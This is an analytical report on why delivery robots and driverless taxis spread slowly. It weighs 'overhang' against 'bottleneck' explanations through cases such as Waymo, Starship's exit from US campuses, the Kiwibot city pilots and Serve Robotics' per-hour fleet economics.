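# Overhang or bottleneck: why capable robots and self-driving services spread slowly

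## Overhang and bottleneck: two explanations of slow adoption

Delivery robots and driverless taxis are in paid service in several cities, but people still deliver most meals and parcels and drive most taxis. Earlier inventions such as electricity, the computer and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. The reasons for such delays matter for predicting how soon machines will take over a given job.

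Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Yet the research firm YipitData put the robotaxi share of ride-hailing spending at only 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Robot couriers, which cover the last mile of a delivery from shop or depot to customer, earn little so far. Serve Robotics, which runs a fleet of them on American pavements, had revenue of $2.83 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Sanders, 2026, *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*).

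One explanation for slow adoption is an overhang, meaning that the technology is ready and people could use it profitably but do not yet do so. The other is a bottleneck, a missing condition that limits use however good the other parts are. The problem may be in the machine, which might get stuck too often, or outside it, as when a city refuses a permit or a customer lives up three flights of stairs.

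Both explanations fit low use today, but they differ over what comes next. With an overhang, use should rise fast once buyers catch up, because nobody has to invent or build anything further. Publicity or a few satisfied neighbours may be enough to start the rise. With a bottleneck, growth stays slow until someone supplies the missing condition, and extra robots or advertising do little in the meantime. Growth can be fast after that too, so a steep rise does not show which explanation was right unless we also know what changed just before it.

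### Where the idea of an overhang comes from

The term "overhang" entered discussions of AI through computer hardware. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg summarised a talk he gave with Carl Shulman about the order in which the ingredients of human-level AI might arrive. If fast hardware arrives last, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. Little will remain for further copies, and growth will follow the supply of new machines. If software arrives last, because it depends on rare insights that a larger research staff cannot find much faster, hardware will keep improving during the wait. Once the software works, its makers can run many copies at once, or much faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and expected it to bring a sharp jump.

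In this early version, the overhang and the bottleneck are parts of one mechanism, in which one input piles up because another is scarce. Something similar could happen with robots. If a delivery service lacked only a permit, its engineers would keep improving the robots while the city deliberated, and the service would deploy several years of improvements at once when the permit arrived.

The research group AI Impacts gives a definition close to Sandberg's. Its *Hardware overhang* uses the term only for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software. "Compute overhang" means nearly the same thing, but people use it more loosely. *Taboo compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that researchers use several definitions and proposes one based on how quickly developers could scale up the largest training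 runs.

The phrase "capability overhang" came later. In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied it to OpenAI's model GPT-4, in a passage that Simon Willison quoted on a weblog. Clark meant that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that users would find out over the following years. OpenAI shifted the meaning in January 2026, when *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later George Osborne, a former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, launched a full report on the subject. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) presented the report as a warning that a few countries could pull far ahead of the rest.

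That report, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), defines the overhang more narrowly, as the gap between what AI tools can do and what an ordinary user does with them. To measure it, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Across more than 70 countries, the leading countries used three times as many per person as the lagging ones. Even among monthly active users at businesses, 19% had never tried the data analysis tool.

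These numbers show that some customers use the product far more heavily than others, but the median customer would not necessarily gain by copying the heavy user, whose work may be different. The German technology outlet heise online complained in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that OpenAI treats heavier use of reasoning as higher productivity and would itself benefit most if use went up. OpenAI concedes that the measure is an imperfect proxy.

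Under the stricter definition, which requires that people could use the capability profitably now, the word "overhang" also fits only part of the gap OpenAI describes. OpenAI expects the gap to persist unless governments and companies act, and lists connectivity, affordability, skills and the mix of industries among its possible causes. Several of these are missing conditions. A worker with no reliable internet connection, for example, faces a bottleneck even if the software is excellent.

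The prediction of a quick catch-up has had one broad historical test, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* A researcher searched a database of 135 technology records and 21 further case studies, several hundred graphs in all, for a pause caused by an outside event and followed by unusually fast progress, and found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid gains followed, but they still fell short of the earlier trend.

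This is weaker evidence about robots than it may appear, because it concerns technical progress after a ban or a war, whereas a robot fleet that spreads slowly has not stopped improving. Still, it counts against treating a sudden release as the normal outcome. AI Impacts suggests, among other reasons, that investors and skilled workers leave a stalled field and that governments rarely lift a restriction completely. Both could apply to a delivery company that spends five years waiting for a permit.

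### Safety and institutions as speed limits

The best-known argument on the other side is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if AI methods improve rapidly. They distinguish four stages that popular accounts tend to merge, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which those decisions add up.

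Some of the limits come from safety. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use statistical predictions about individuals to make decisions, for instance about criminal risk or insurance. Most of these still run on simple regression models that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting complex models to the difficulty of testing them for every situation in which they will be used. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a warning is only useful before then.

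Driving is the main physical example. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows driving in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could scale up from one round to the next.

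Other limits come from people and organisations. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factories became more productive once their owners had rebuilt the layout around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this history, from the economist Paul David, as evidence that technology spreads at the pace of institutional change.

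The electricity case does not fit the idea of an overhang well, however. Factory owners were slow to electrify partly because electric motors brought little gain in factories with the old layout. To use the motors very profitably, they needed a new kind of factory. Much of what looks like hesitation in hindsight may have been a correct judgment of the costs at the time.

Even if safety limits how much larger each round of deployment can be than the last, growth can still compound. For example, if regulators and engineers allow a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars to double every year, it has 3,200 cars after five years and 102,400 after ten. Nearly all of the growth that the public notices comes at the end, so a newspaper reader in year nine could easily conclude that an overhang had just been released, even though the fleet had doubled every year.

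Critics dispute the inference that AI is an ordinary technology because its effects arrive slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. This objection largely accepts the account of past delays. The disagreement is over whether the same delays will continue once AI can do more of the work of building, testing and selling products, and the history of electricity cannot settle that. The case for continued delay is somewhat stronger for robots than for software, since a car or a courier robot has to gather much of its evidence on real streets, where a mistake can injure someone.

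### Demonstrated and deployable capability

Much of the confusion over whether a robot is "ready" comes from using the word for two standards. Demonstrated capability is what a system has done at least once, often in conditions its makers chose, while deployable capability is what it does reliably, safely and cheaply enough in ordinary service. In *Capability vs. Deployability*, Tinelli defines a deployable robot as one that fails gracefully, can be maintained by people who did not build it, works 99.5% of the time it is supposed to, and has costs that make sense at the volume the first customer will buy. For a laundry-folding robot working eight hours a day, six days a week, 99.5% allows about 14 minutes of downtime a week.

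A high average score can hide how far a machine is from that bar. a16z's *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay from a venture capital firm with an interest in the field, gives the example of a robot that succeeds 95% of the time overall but fails half the time on the tenth of cases that differ from its training. All of its failures come from that tenth, so in a building where half the cases are unfamiliar, it would succeed only 75% of the time. The robot lacks transfer, the ability to do a task with new objects or in new places without retraining.

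An edge case is a rare situation that the makers did not build or train the system to handle. They often respond by restricting the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and hours in which a system is meant to work without a human driver. Regulators can also impose such restrictions. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars entered construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

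Another response is remote assistance, in which a person at a distance helps a robot or car that is stuck or unsure. This keeps the service running, but demonstrations seldom include its cost. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Takeshi Ando, who works in robotics at Panasonic, describes a system with few reported collisions that a trained engineer restarts repeatedly and for which a building manager negotiates access before every run. Ando argues that this hidden labour grows with each new site. The cost depends heavily on whether this labour grows in proportion to the fleet, or more slowly as one helper learns to cover many machines.

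Cost also depends on utilisation, the share of a machine's available time or distance that goes on paid work. If a robot costs the same whether it makes two deliveries a day or twenty, each delivery costs ten times as much when it makes only two. Even in Waymo's record month, its Californian cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Low utilisation may come from poor software, but it may equally come from weak demand or badly placed depots.

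These distinctions allow three diagnoses of slow adoption, each with a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | What is missing | What would raise use | Growth to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is not good enough | Deployable capability, whatever it has done in demonstrations | Better reliability, safety or cost per task | Slow, at the pace of engineering |
| The machine is good enough, but something else is missing | Orders, permission, a door it can open | Supplying that condition | Flat at first, then possibly quick |
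| Nothing is missing but time | Habit, awareness, the next purchasing round | Waiting, or a sales effort | Fast once it starts |

Only the last row describes an overhang. It is also the clearest case of deployment lag, the time between deployable capability and widespread use. Counting that lag from the first impressive video makes it look far longer than it is, because the years when engineers were still raising reliability belong in the first row. a16z attributes part of the gap in robotics to ordinary lag and the rest to technical and operational problems that reinforce one another, so if it is right, waiting alone will not close the gap. Failures require human help, which raises costs. High costs keep fleets small, and small fleets collect little of the data that would prevent the failures.

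### Finding the binding constraint

Most technologies that spread slowly lack several things at once, and listing them does little to show which one to fix. A condition is the binding constraint if relaxing it, with everything else unchanged, would raise use now.

Suppose a company has 100 robots, each able to make 10 deliveries a day, in a district that produces 400 suitable orders a day. (These numbers, and all those in the rest of this passage, are invented.) Doubling the fleet leaves deliveries at 400. Making the robots faster doesn't raise deliveries either, unless the extra speed attracts customers. Doubling the orders raises deliveries to 800, so orders are the binding constraint. Once orders pass 1,000 a day, the fleet becomes the constraint and advertising no longer raises deliveries. The test's answer therefore applies only to one place and one period.

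The same logic explains why an average score is a poor guide. Ando proposes that dimensions such as safety, security and governance should work as gates, so that failing any one of them caps or blocks a robot's readiness, however skilled it is at the task. Commercial viability is not a gate in this proposal, because poor economics usually makes a deployment less valuable without making it illegitimate. That is reasonable for certifying a robot, but an explanation of adoption should also treat price as a gate, because a service that costs more than customers will pay stays small however safe it is.

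Small limits can also combine to exclude many orders. Suppose a robot can take an order only if seven conditions hold: the restaurant is in the service area, the customer is within range, the food fits in the compartment, the weather is tolerable, the route is passable, the city allows robots on it, and the customer is willing to come to the kerb. If each condition holds for 90% of orders, independently of the others, robots can take 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of orders. More than half still need a human courier, although each condition alone excludes only 10%.

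In this chain, completely removing any one of the seven obstacles raises the share of orders that qualify from 48% to only 53%, so no condition stands out and a company would have to work on several together. If the chance that the customer will come to the kerb were 50% instead, only 27% of orders would qualify. That condition would then be the binding constraint, because fixing it alone would again raise the share to 53%, while fixing any other would raise it only to 30%.

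The share of orders that qualify depends on whether the conditions are independent. If the same orders failed all seven, 90% would qualify; if no order failed more than one, only 30% would. Real obstacles probably overlap somewhat, since tall apartment blocks tend to have both locked lobbies and customers who would rather not come down.

To grow tenfold with the same rescue crew, a delivery fleet must cut its failure rate tenfold. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day at 99% reliability has 100 failures a day. If each failure takes a person half an hour to fix, that is 50 hours of work a day, or more than six full shifts. At 99.9% reliability, the fleet has 10 failures a day, which take five hours to fix. If it then grows to 100,000 deliveries a day at the same reliability, it has 100 failures a day again.

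Reliable delivery is harder because each trip has many steps. If a trip has ten steps, such as crossing a road or finding the right entrance, and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole trip succeeds about 99% of the time. For 99.9% of trips to succeed, each step must succeed roughly 99.99% of the time.

The value of an extra nine of reliability depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a delivery earns a margin of $1 before rescues, and each rescue costs $20. At 95% reliability, rescues use up the whole margin, and the service has no reason to expand. At 99% they cost 20 cents per delivery, which makes the business viable, and at 99.9% they cost 2 cents. The step from 99% to 99.9% therefore adds 18 cents to the margin on each delivery. If the robots are already idle for lack of orders, that step may not increase deliveries unless the company passes the saving on to customers.

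## Amazon Scout, FedEx Roxo, Nuro and Starship

On 6 October 2022, Amazon and FedEx each gave up a delivery robot they had unveiled in 2019. The next month Nuro, a Californian company that built larger driverless vehicles for road deliveries, cut a fifth of its staff. Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia in 2014, kept using a less capable robot than FedEx's and passed 10 million deliveries in April 2026. Most of those deliveries were on American university campuses, and in June 2026 the company announced that it was leaving the campuses.

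### The robots that companies dropped

Amazon's Scout was an electric box on six wheels, about the size of a small cooler. According to Supermarket News' *Amazon shelves pilot of robotic delivery vehicle* (2022), six Scouts began carrying small packages around a neighbourhood in Snohomish County, Washington, in early 2019. Amazon later extended the trial to Irvine in California, Franklin in Tennessee, and Atlanta. Gizmodo reported that human "ambassadors" supervised the robots. The trial could test navigation and customers' reactions, but it could not save much labour while a person still went along.

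Amazon said customer feedback had shown that parts of the programme "weren't meeting customers' needs", but did not name them. *Amazon ends testing of Scout delivery robots* (Crowe, 2022) reports that Bloomberg, which broke the story, linked the decision to slowing sales growth and a wider retreat from experimental projects. Amazon's stated reason is operational, and the timing suggests a commercial one as well. Amazon did not mention a technical failure, but the robot still needed a person to accompany it after more than three years, so it was not ready to deploy.

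FedEx and DEKA developed a more ambitious robot, Roxo, on the base of DEKA's iBot, an electric wheelchair that climbs steps. According to autoevolution, Roxo could climb steps and kerbs, carry 100 lb and travel at 10 mph, while human operators watched and could take over. Automotive Fleet reported that it weighed 450 lb and that FedEx meant it to use pavements, bike lanes and roadsides within three to five miles of a shop.

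Roxo's public record consists mostly of demonstrations. In 2019 it brought a pizza to the television host Jimmy Fallon, made a test run at an arena in Memphis and appeared in Dubai. FedEx's chief transformation officer, Sriram Krishnasamy, ended the project in a staff memo quoted in Robotics 24/7's *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service*. He wrote that Roxo "did not meet necessary near-term value requirements" for an internal reorganisation programme called DRIVE. FedEx's reason was commercial, as it judged that the robot would take too long to pay off while demand for FedEx's services was slowing.

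Nuro's vehicles were small pods that drove on the road, and they were the first to receive a federal exemption from certain vehicle design rules, according to Robotics & Automation News' *An update on the progress and challenges of autonomous ground-based delivery robots*. Nuro's trials included grocery and pizza deliveries in Houston. In November 2022 it laid off about 300 people. The founders told employees that the company had grown too fast while capital was abundant and had since faced worse economic conditions (Hawkins, 2022). Nuro later turned from its own delivery vehicles to licensing its driving software, including for driverless taxis. This change suggests that Nuro valued its software more than its delivery service, since the software could be used beyond delivery.

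All three explanations come from 2022, when investors were pulling back. Starship was affected too, and cut staff and service areas that year because funding was harder to get, according to Supply Chain Dive. Amazon and FedEx could cancel a robot and keep delivering parcels by van, but Starship had no other business to fall back on. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of a better robot than it may seem.

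### The Kiwibot pilots in four cities

Amazon and FedEx explained their decisions in a few sentences, but a 2022 study of Kiwibot's delivery robots describes in more detail what can go wrong on an ordinary street. Researchers from the University of Oregon's Urbanism Next Center and the consultancy CityFi worked with the Knight Foundation, an American charity that funded pilots in Pittsburgh, Detroit, San José and Miami-Dade County. Kiwibot, a start-up known mainly for campus deliveries, supplied fewer than ten robots to each place. Over six months the robots made thousands of deliveries, some real and some simulated, within a radius of 1.5 miles. The researchers also asked thousands of passers-by, business owners and others for their views, according to Streetsblog SF's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians*.

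Pavements caused trouble almost at once. The robots could not operate in one key Pittsburgh neighbourhood because of cracked paving, overgrown bushes and parked cars. In Detroit they struggled with a wide road where the walk signal was too short and the central island was inaccessible. Some of the San José robots got stuck or tipped over, and people had to set them upright. Drivers hit robots several times. "For these robots to work, the city has to be walkable," said Nico Larco, who directs the Oregon centre and co-wrote the study. He said the same narrow pavements and missing ramps obstruct people too.

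A better robot might handle cracked paving, but it could do less about a walk signal that is too short or a car parked across the pavement, which only the city or the driver can fix. Some of the robots mapped bad stretches of pavement, though Larco doubted that cities would have the money to repair them.

Residents were mostly curious, and participants reported no significant conflicts between robots and pedestrians. Larco warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the fleets were tiny and some of the usual routes had few pedestrians. People might react very differently to a hundred robots on a crowded pavement.

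The finding about shops is the most relevant to the idea of an overhang. The researchers had hoped robots would give small businesses a cheap delivery service during the pandemic, but some of the shops had no website, much less an ordering system that could send a job to a robot. The bottleneck for those shops was ordering, so even a perfect robot would have had nothing to deliver. Delivery apps such as Uber Eats and Grubhub can fill that gap because they already have the orders, which may explain why robot companies are so keen to work with them.

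The researchers also concluded that the robots were not ready to meet essential needs. Larco gave the example of medicine, where a wealthy customer whose delivery fails can drive to the pharmacy, but an older person who depends on the robot may have no other way to get it. This advice favours using robots for takeaway meals, where a failed delivery does the least harm but the margin on each order is small.

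### What a campus supplies

Starship's robot carries about three shopping bags at up to 4 mph and cannot climb stairs or enter buildings, according to WPI, a university in Massachusetts that used it. These limits matter less on a campus than elsewhere. Restaurants and dormitories are close together, so a slow robot can still deliver food warm. Paths are usually wide and connected, and students will often come to the door. Many also pay with meal-plan money they have already set aside.

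Orders are also dense on campuses. Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026) describes students as hungry at odd hours and unwilling to walk 15 minutes for dinner. In 2018, The Robot Report quoted Starship co-founder Ahti Heinla as saying that suburbs were a poor market because people there are at work and seldom order food, whereas food is the most popular thing to order on a corporate campus.

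A campus also has one organisation that can settle most questions. At Notre Dame in Indiana, the delivery app Grubhub planned the robots' routes with the university's operations and safety staff before the launch, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame food delivery robots join mass exodus from college campuses* (2026). In a city, planning the routes might involve the council, the highways department, several landlords and every restaurant.

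Emails from the University of North Carolina at Charlotte show how much a willing landlord can do to help delivery robots. 404 Media obtained them through a public records request and described them in *‘Student Should Have a Healthy-Looking BMI’*. When Starship launched on the campus in March 2023, its robots had great difficulty crossing streets, and staff and students reported waits of 10 to 15 minutes. Some crossings showed a walk signal only after someone pressed a button, which the robots could not do. Starship suggested making the signals automatic, and the university put the request to its police department.

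The university made or considered other adjustments. After a robot fell off a kerb that had no ramp, a university official asked for that crossing to be removed from the route map. Another robot drove under caution tape into a work zone because the tape hung about three feet up, above the robot's view. The university then considered notifying Starship of blocked pavements. Staff propped open a door at night where the robots were stored, until they began discussing automatic doors. The university also estimated that it would cost $30,000 to design a service hub for the robots and about $110,000 to bring utilities to it, though it is unclear who paid.

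Starship told the university that the robots were 99% autonomous and that a call centre handled the rest. That figure excludes the work of people on campus who cleaned the robots, let them into the building and helped them at crossings. Part of the robots' reliability therefore came from the university's own staff and rules.

By August 2023 there were too few robots for the evening rush. Compass, the catering contractor, had launched a late-night menu that students could order only through Starship's app. It hoped to sell to 3–5% of nearly 7,000 residents each evening, or roughly 210 to 350 orders. On at least one night orders were waiting with no robot to carry them, and the app stopped taking new ones. Compass asked for more robots. The usual complaint is that robots lack work, but during those hours the number of robots limited deliveries.

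The rush also shows why a fleet can be too small and underused on the same day. The 350 orders average 70 an hour over the five hours of the late-night menu. If each robot made two trips an hour, the campus would need 35 robots, and many would get little use the next morning.

### Starship's figures and its departure

Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives the company's latest totals as 10 million deliveries, more than 3,000 robots, about 300 locations in eight countries and 22 million kilometres of driving. According to the company, a robot delivery costs $3–4 less than one by a human courier. Starship has not published the accounts behind that saving, so outsiders cannot tell whether the comparison includes the cost of remote staff, repairs and idle robots.

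Most of Starship's deliveries were on campuses. In January 2026, its *Robots Have Become the Most Popular ‘Students’ on Campus* (2026) put American campus orders since 2019 at almost 7 million, about three quarters of a worldwide total of just over 9 million. The recent share is lower, at around 60%. Starship counted 1.2 million campus orders in 2025, and its worldwide total rose from 8 million in April 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Starship Technologies Surpasses 8 Million Deliveries* (2025), to 10 million a year later.

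Starship left the campus market because the work stops when students go home. Valentin Naidja, the company's senior vice president of revenue, told Axios that a robot doing 15 deliveries a day all year is much better than one doing 12 or 13 for six or seven months. The year-round robot would make about two to two and a half times as many deliveries. In a statement to Food On Demand, Heinla called campus work "seasonal and contract-driven" and grocery delivery a 365-day business.

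Starship's own totals suggest that its robots are much less busy than Naidja's example. Two million deliveries a year across 3,000 robots is fewer than two per robot per day. The fleet grew during the year, but even with an average of 2,000 robots, each would have made fewer than three a day. The 1,200 or so robots on American campuses made about 1,000 deliveries each in 2025, or around five a day over a seven-month season. By the same rough arithmetic, the robots elsewhere made fewer than 500 each in a year. Many of them may have been new, which would lower the average. Still, these totals don't show that Starship's city robots were already busier than its campus ones.

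Each robot can make more deliveries on a busy campus. At Ohio State University, 125 robots from Avride, a rival based in Texas, typically make about 1,500 deliveries a day, or 12 per robot. The university had nearly 235,000 deliveries over the 2025–26 academic year.

Starship left university campuses quickly. On 4 June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would move more than 1,200 campus robots to grocery work in Europe and the United States, and promised continuity through the start of the new academic year. By 10 June the robots had stopped operating at UNC Charlotte, according to the university's Dining Services in *Campus Delivery Service Update* (2026). At the end of the month Heinla told Fierce Sensors, in *Freshman trauma*, that the whole campus business would wind down over the summer. Starship also cut a fifth of its staff, the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости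 reported in *Starship сокращает пятую часть сотрудников и уходит из университетов США* (2026).

Other companies moved in within weeks. Avride, which had worked on four campuses the year before, took over 21 of Starship's, including George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship had started its campus service in 2019. Kiwibot, which now calls itself Robot.com, announced ten more campuses with Grubhub in September, in *Robot.com and Grubhub Expand Autonomous Delivery to 10 New Campuses* (2026). These universities already had the routes, the ordering system and the customers, so use could recover as fast as a new supplier could deliver machines and crews.

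The supply of replacement robots is also limited. WPI doesn't expect its replacements until summer 2027 because so many campuses lost their service at once, according to its *An Update on Starship Food Delivery Robots*. The University of Tulsa administration had announced no replacement by late September, according to The Collegian's *Starship robots blast off to bigger markets* (2026).

Starship's survey of 5,000 students found that 97% liked or loved the robots, but students who like them don't always order from them. At Miami University in Ohio, one student interviewed for The Miami Student's *Outrage or apathy* (2026) had never ordered from the robots but enjoyed seeing them. Another had used them once, found the delivery slow and decided that it wasn't worth the cost. A third valued them because nobody could steal the food on the way.

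### Pavement rules and public objections

Delivery robots take up pavement space needed by people who have no other safe place to go. In 2019 a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh described a delivery robot blocking the way onto the pavement, which left them in the road as the traffic light turned green. Blind people may trip over a robot or break a cane on it, and a guide dog may not know how to get past. Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young describe these problems in the Canadian magazine Policy Options and argue that cities should study the effects before fleets grow.

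In a five-day study on Northern Arizona University's campus in 2021, researchers recorded 40 dangerous near-misses between robots and pedestrians and 60 encounters of moderate risk. The robots were at fault in most of them. Good paths and a cooperative landlord evidently do not prevent conflicts with pedestrians. The Charlotte records include a more serious case, in which a driver watching Starship robots at a junction hit a student and broke several bones in her face.

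Speed and weight make a collision worse. MacGregor and Young cite crash tests in which a 60 kg robot moving at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children. Pavement robots such as Starship's generally stay below 45 kg and 7 km/h, but Idaho and Florida allow 16 km/h. Roxo, at about 200 kg and 16 km/h, would have carried roughly seven times the kinetic energy of the robot in those tests. The motors and wheels that let a robot climb steps add weight, so a robot that can reach more front doors can be harder to allow on pavements.

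Toronto went furthest when its council banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes in December 2021. The city's accessibility committee had raised safety concerns and pointed to Ontario's disability law. A local company, Tiny Mile, had planned to run 200 robots by 2023 but never did. MacGregor and Young, whose article uses 2024 sales figures, report no repeal. Ottawa imposed restrictions soon after Toronto, for similar reasons.

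The ban was a bottleneck for Tiny Mile because no improvement to the robot would have made the service legal. It may not have been the only one, since planning for 200 robots does not show that the company could have found work for them.

A new national rule in the US also restricts new foreign-made robots. Starship builds its robots in Estonia, and Avride's come from Taiwan. Naidja told Axios that meeting the sourcing and assembly requirements could make robot delivery "unprofitable for everybody". Starship has an interest in saying so, but if it really saves only $3–4 a delivery, a robot that makes few deliveries a day would struggle to recover a higher purchase price.

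### A capable robot or a well-chosen place

The change of supplier in 2026 is the best evidence that the campus setting mattered. Avride's robot is much larger than Starship's and can hold five or six large pizzas, yet it took over the same job on the same campuses. Kiwibot's robots could not operate on the pavements in part of Pittsburgh, but their maker is adding universities. Roxo had abilities that Starship's robot lacks but never found a regular route. These cases suggest that the campus explains a good deal of the robots' success.

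The robot still had to be good enough. Starship's seven million orders go far beyond a demonstration, while Scout's trials never reached ordinary service without a chaperone. Heinla says closed, controlled sites gave Starship the experience and data to operate in open cities. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar loop for self-driving cars, in which each round of use makes wider use possible.

The main evidence for that account comes from Finland, where Starship says it makes about one in five grocery deliveries, with more than 800 robots. In September 2026 it extended its service with the delivery company Wolt to the city of Kuopio (Yli-Korhonen, 2026, *Woltin ja Starshipin kuljetusrobotit laajenevat Kuopioon*). Finnish cities are not closed sites with a single landlord, so the robots clearly can work outside campuses. But Finland may be a favourable place for them, with willing grocers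 and an app that already has customers, and Starship's figures do not separate those advantages from the quality of the robots.

Starship had less success in Sheffield, where it launched with Uber Eats in 2026 and withdrew after five months. The company said that the pilot had ended and that it would review the results before deciding whether to return, according to Retail Gazette's *Starship Technologies delivery robots pulled from Sheffield after five-month trial* (2026). Тітаренко, in *Повстання проти машин*, instead blames vandalism and residents' fears about privacy and jobs. If that is right, Sheffield lacked the public tolerance for robots that a campus tends to have.

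American grocery delivery will be a harder test for Starship than Finland, because the company has to find new retail partners and work on streets it did not help to prepare. It expects its grocery business to grow tenfold in two years. If it starts from the roughly 800,000 deliveries a year it makes outside American campuses, that would mean about 8 million. Fewer than 1,500 robots could make that many at Naidja's 15 a day, and Starship already has twice that number of robots. It needs enough orders to keep them busy, in places where people will let them pass.

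## Serve Robotics and Coco: robot couriers in big cities

Serve Robotics built its robots before it had enough orders for them. In late 2024 it had fewer than 60 robots making deliveries on an average day, mostly for Uber Eats. By December 2025 it had put 2,000 on American pavements. In August 2026 it cut its revenue forecast for the year by more than 60% and said it would probably not renew its contract with Uber. Because Serve is listed on Nasdaq, it has to publish the cost of running its fleet, which Starship has not done.

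### From 57 active robots to 2,000 deployed

Serve began as Postmates X, the delivery app's robotics division. Uber bought Postmates in 2020 and spun off the robot business the following year, but remained a shareholder and the main customer. According to 張 (2026), *震撼彈！Uber全面撤資外送機器人新創Serve，背後策略引發關注*, the delivery agreement between Uber and Serve dates to 2022. In May 2023 they expanded it to cover up to 2,000 robots, and Serve later built a fleet of that size.

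Serve averaged 57 active robots, meaning robots making deliveries, in the fourth quarter of 2024, 160 in the second quarter of 2025 and 547 in the fourth. Serve Robotics (2026) says it deployed its 2,000th robot in mid-December 2025, when it was working in 20 cities across six metropolitan areas. The number of restaurants and shops it served rose from about 400 to more than 4,500 during 2025. It spent $37.3 million on property and equipment that year, or roughly $20,000 a robot if nearly all of the money went on robots.

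Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, attributed the speed to what he called a flywheel: data from the streets improves the software, better software makes the fleet more valuable, and the fleet then pays for the next round. In November 2025 Serve Robotics (2025) expected its revenue to grow about tenfold in 2026. The following March it forecast 2026 revenue of about $26 million, including income from Diligent Robotics, a hospital robot maker it had just bought. By then Serve worked with both Uber Eats and DoorDash, which it said covered more than 80% of the American food delivery market.

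This was in effect a forecast that an overhang was about to end. The robots were on the streets and the two largest apps had signed up, so only the orders were missing, and they did not arrive in the second quarter of 2026. Serve Robotics (2026) reported an average of 792 active robots for that quarter, including hospital robots, down from 812 in the first. It lowered its revenue forecast to between $9 million and $10 million.

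Serve had earned $6.2 million in the first half of the year, so the old forecast implied almost $20 million in the second half, and the new one only $3–4 million. The difference is about $45 per robot per day, for 2,000 robots over 184 days. Serve's total revenue in the second quarter was about $18 per robot per day, based on the same fleet size.

A shortage of machines can't explain why fewer than 40% of the deployed robots were active on an average day. The active count includes hospital robots, so the share of pavement robots that were active was even lower.

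### What an available hour earned and cost

Serve also publishes its "daily supply hours", the number of hours a day that its robots are available to make deliveries. These hours include time spent waiting for an order as well as time spent carrying a meal. Dividing the costs in Serve's accounts by these hours gives the hourly cost of keeping a robot available.

In the second quarter of 2026, the robots were available for 9,809 hours a day, or about 893,000 hours over the 91 days. Revenue was $3.24 million, or $3.63 per available hour. Cost of revenue, the direct expense of providing the service, was $12.0 million, or $13.46 per available hour. It excludes research and head-office spending. The same calculation for earlier quarters gives the following figures.

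| Quarter | Active robots per day | Available hours per day | Revenue per available hour | Cost of revenue per available hour | Loss per available hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 160 | 1,723 | $4.09 | $22.33 | $18.23 |
| Q3 2025 | 312 | 3,781 | $1.97 | $14.56 | $12.59 |
| Q4 2025 | 547 | 6,676 | $1.44 | $12.30 | $10.87 |
| Q1 2026 | 812 | 10,295 | $3.22 | $12.94 | $9.71 |
| Q2 2026 | 792 | 9,809 | $3.63 | $13.46 | $9.84 |

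During the expansion of 2025, revenue per available hour fell by about two thirds. Available hours nearly quadrupled between the second and fourth quarters, while revenue rose by little more than a third. Some of the early revenue came from software, which depends little on the number of robots on the street. Excluding it, revenue per available hour still fell by about half, from $2.10 to $1.06. Each new batch of robots brought in much less revenue than the ones before it.

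The cost per hour also fell, from $22.33 to $12.30, because a larger fleet spread the fixed expenses over more hours. The decline stopped in 2026. Available hours dropped by almost 4% between the first and second quarters, but the cost of revenue stayed at $12.0 million. Most of the cost evidently comes from having a fleet, depots and staff, and doesn't fall when the robots work less. Company-wide depreciation alone was $3.7 million in the second quarter, or about $4 per available hour.

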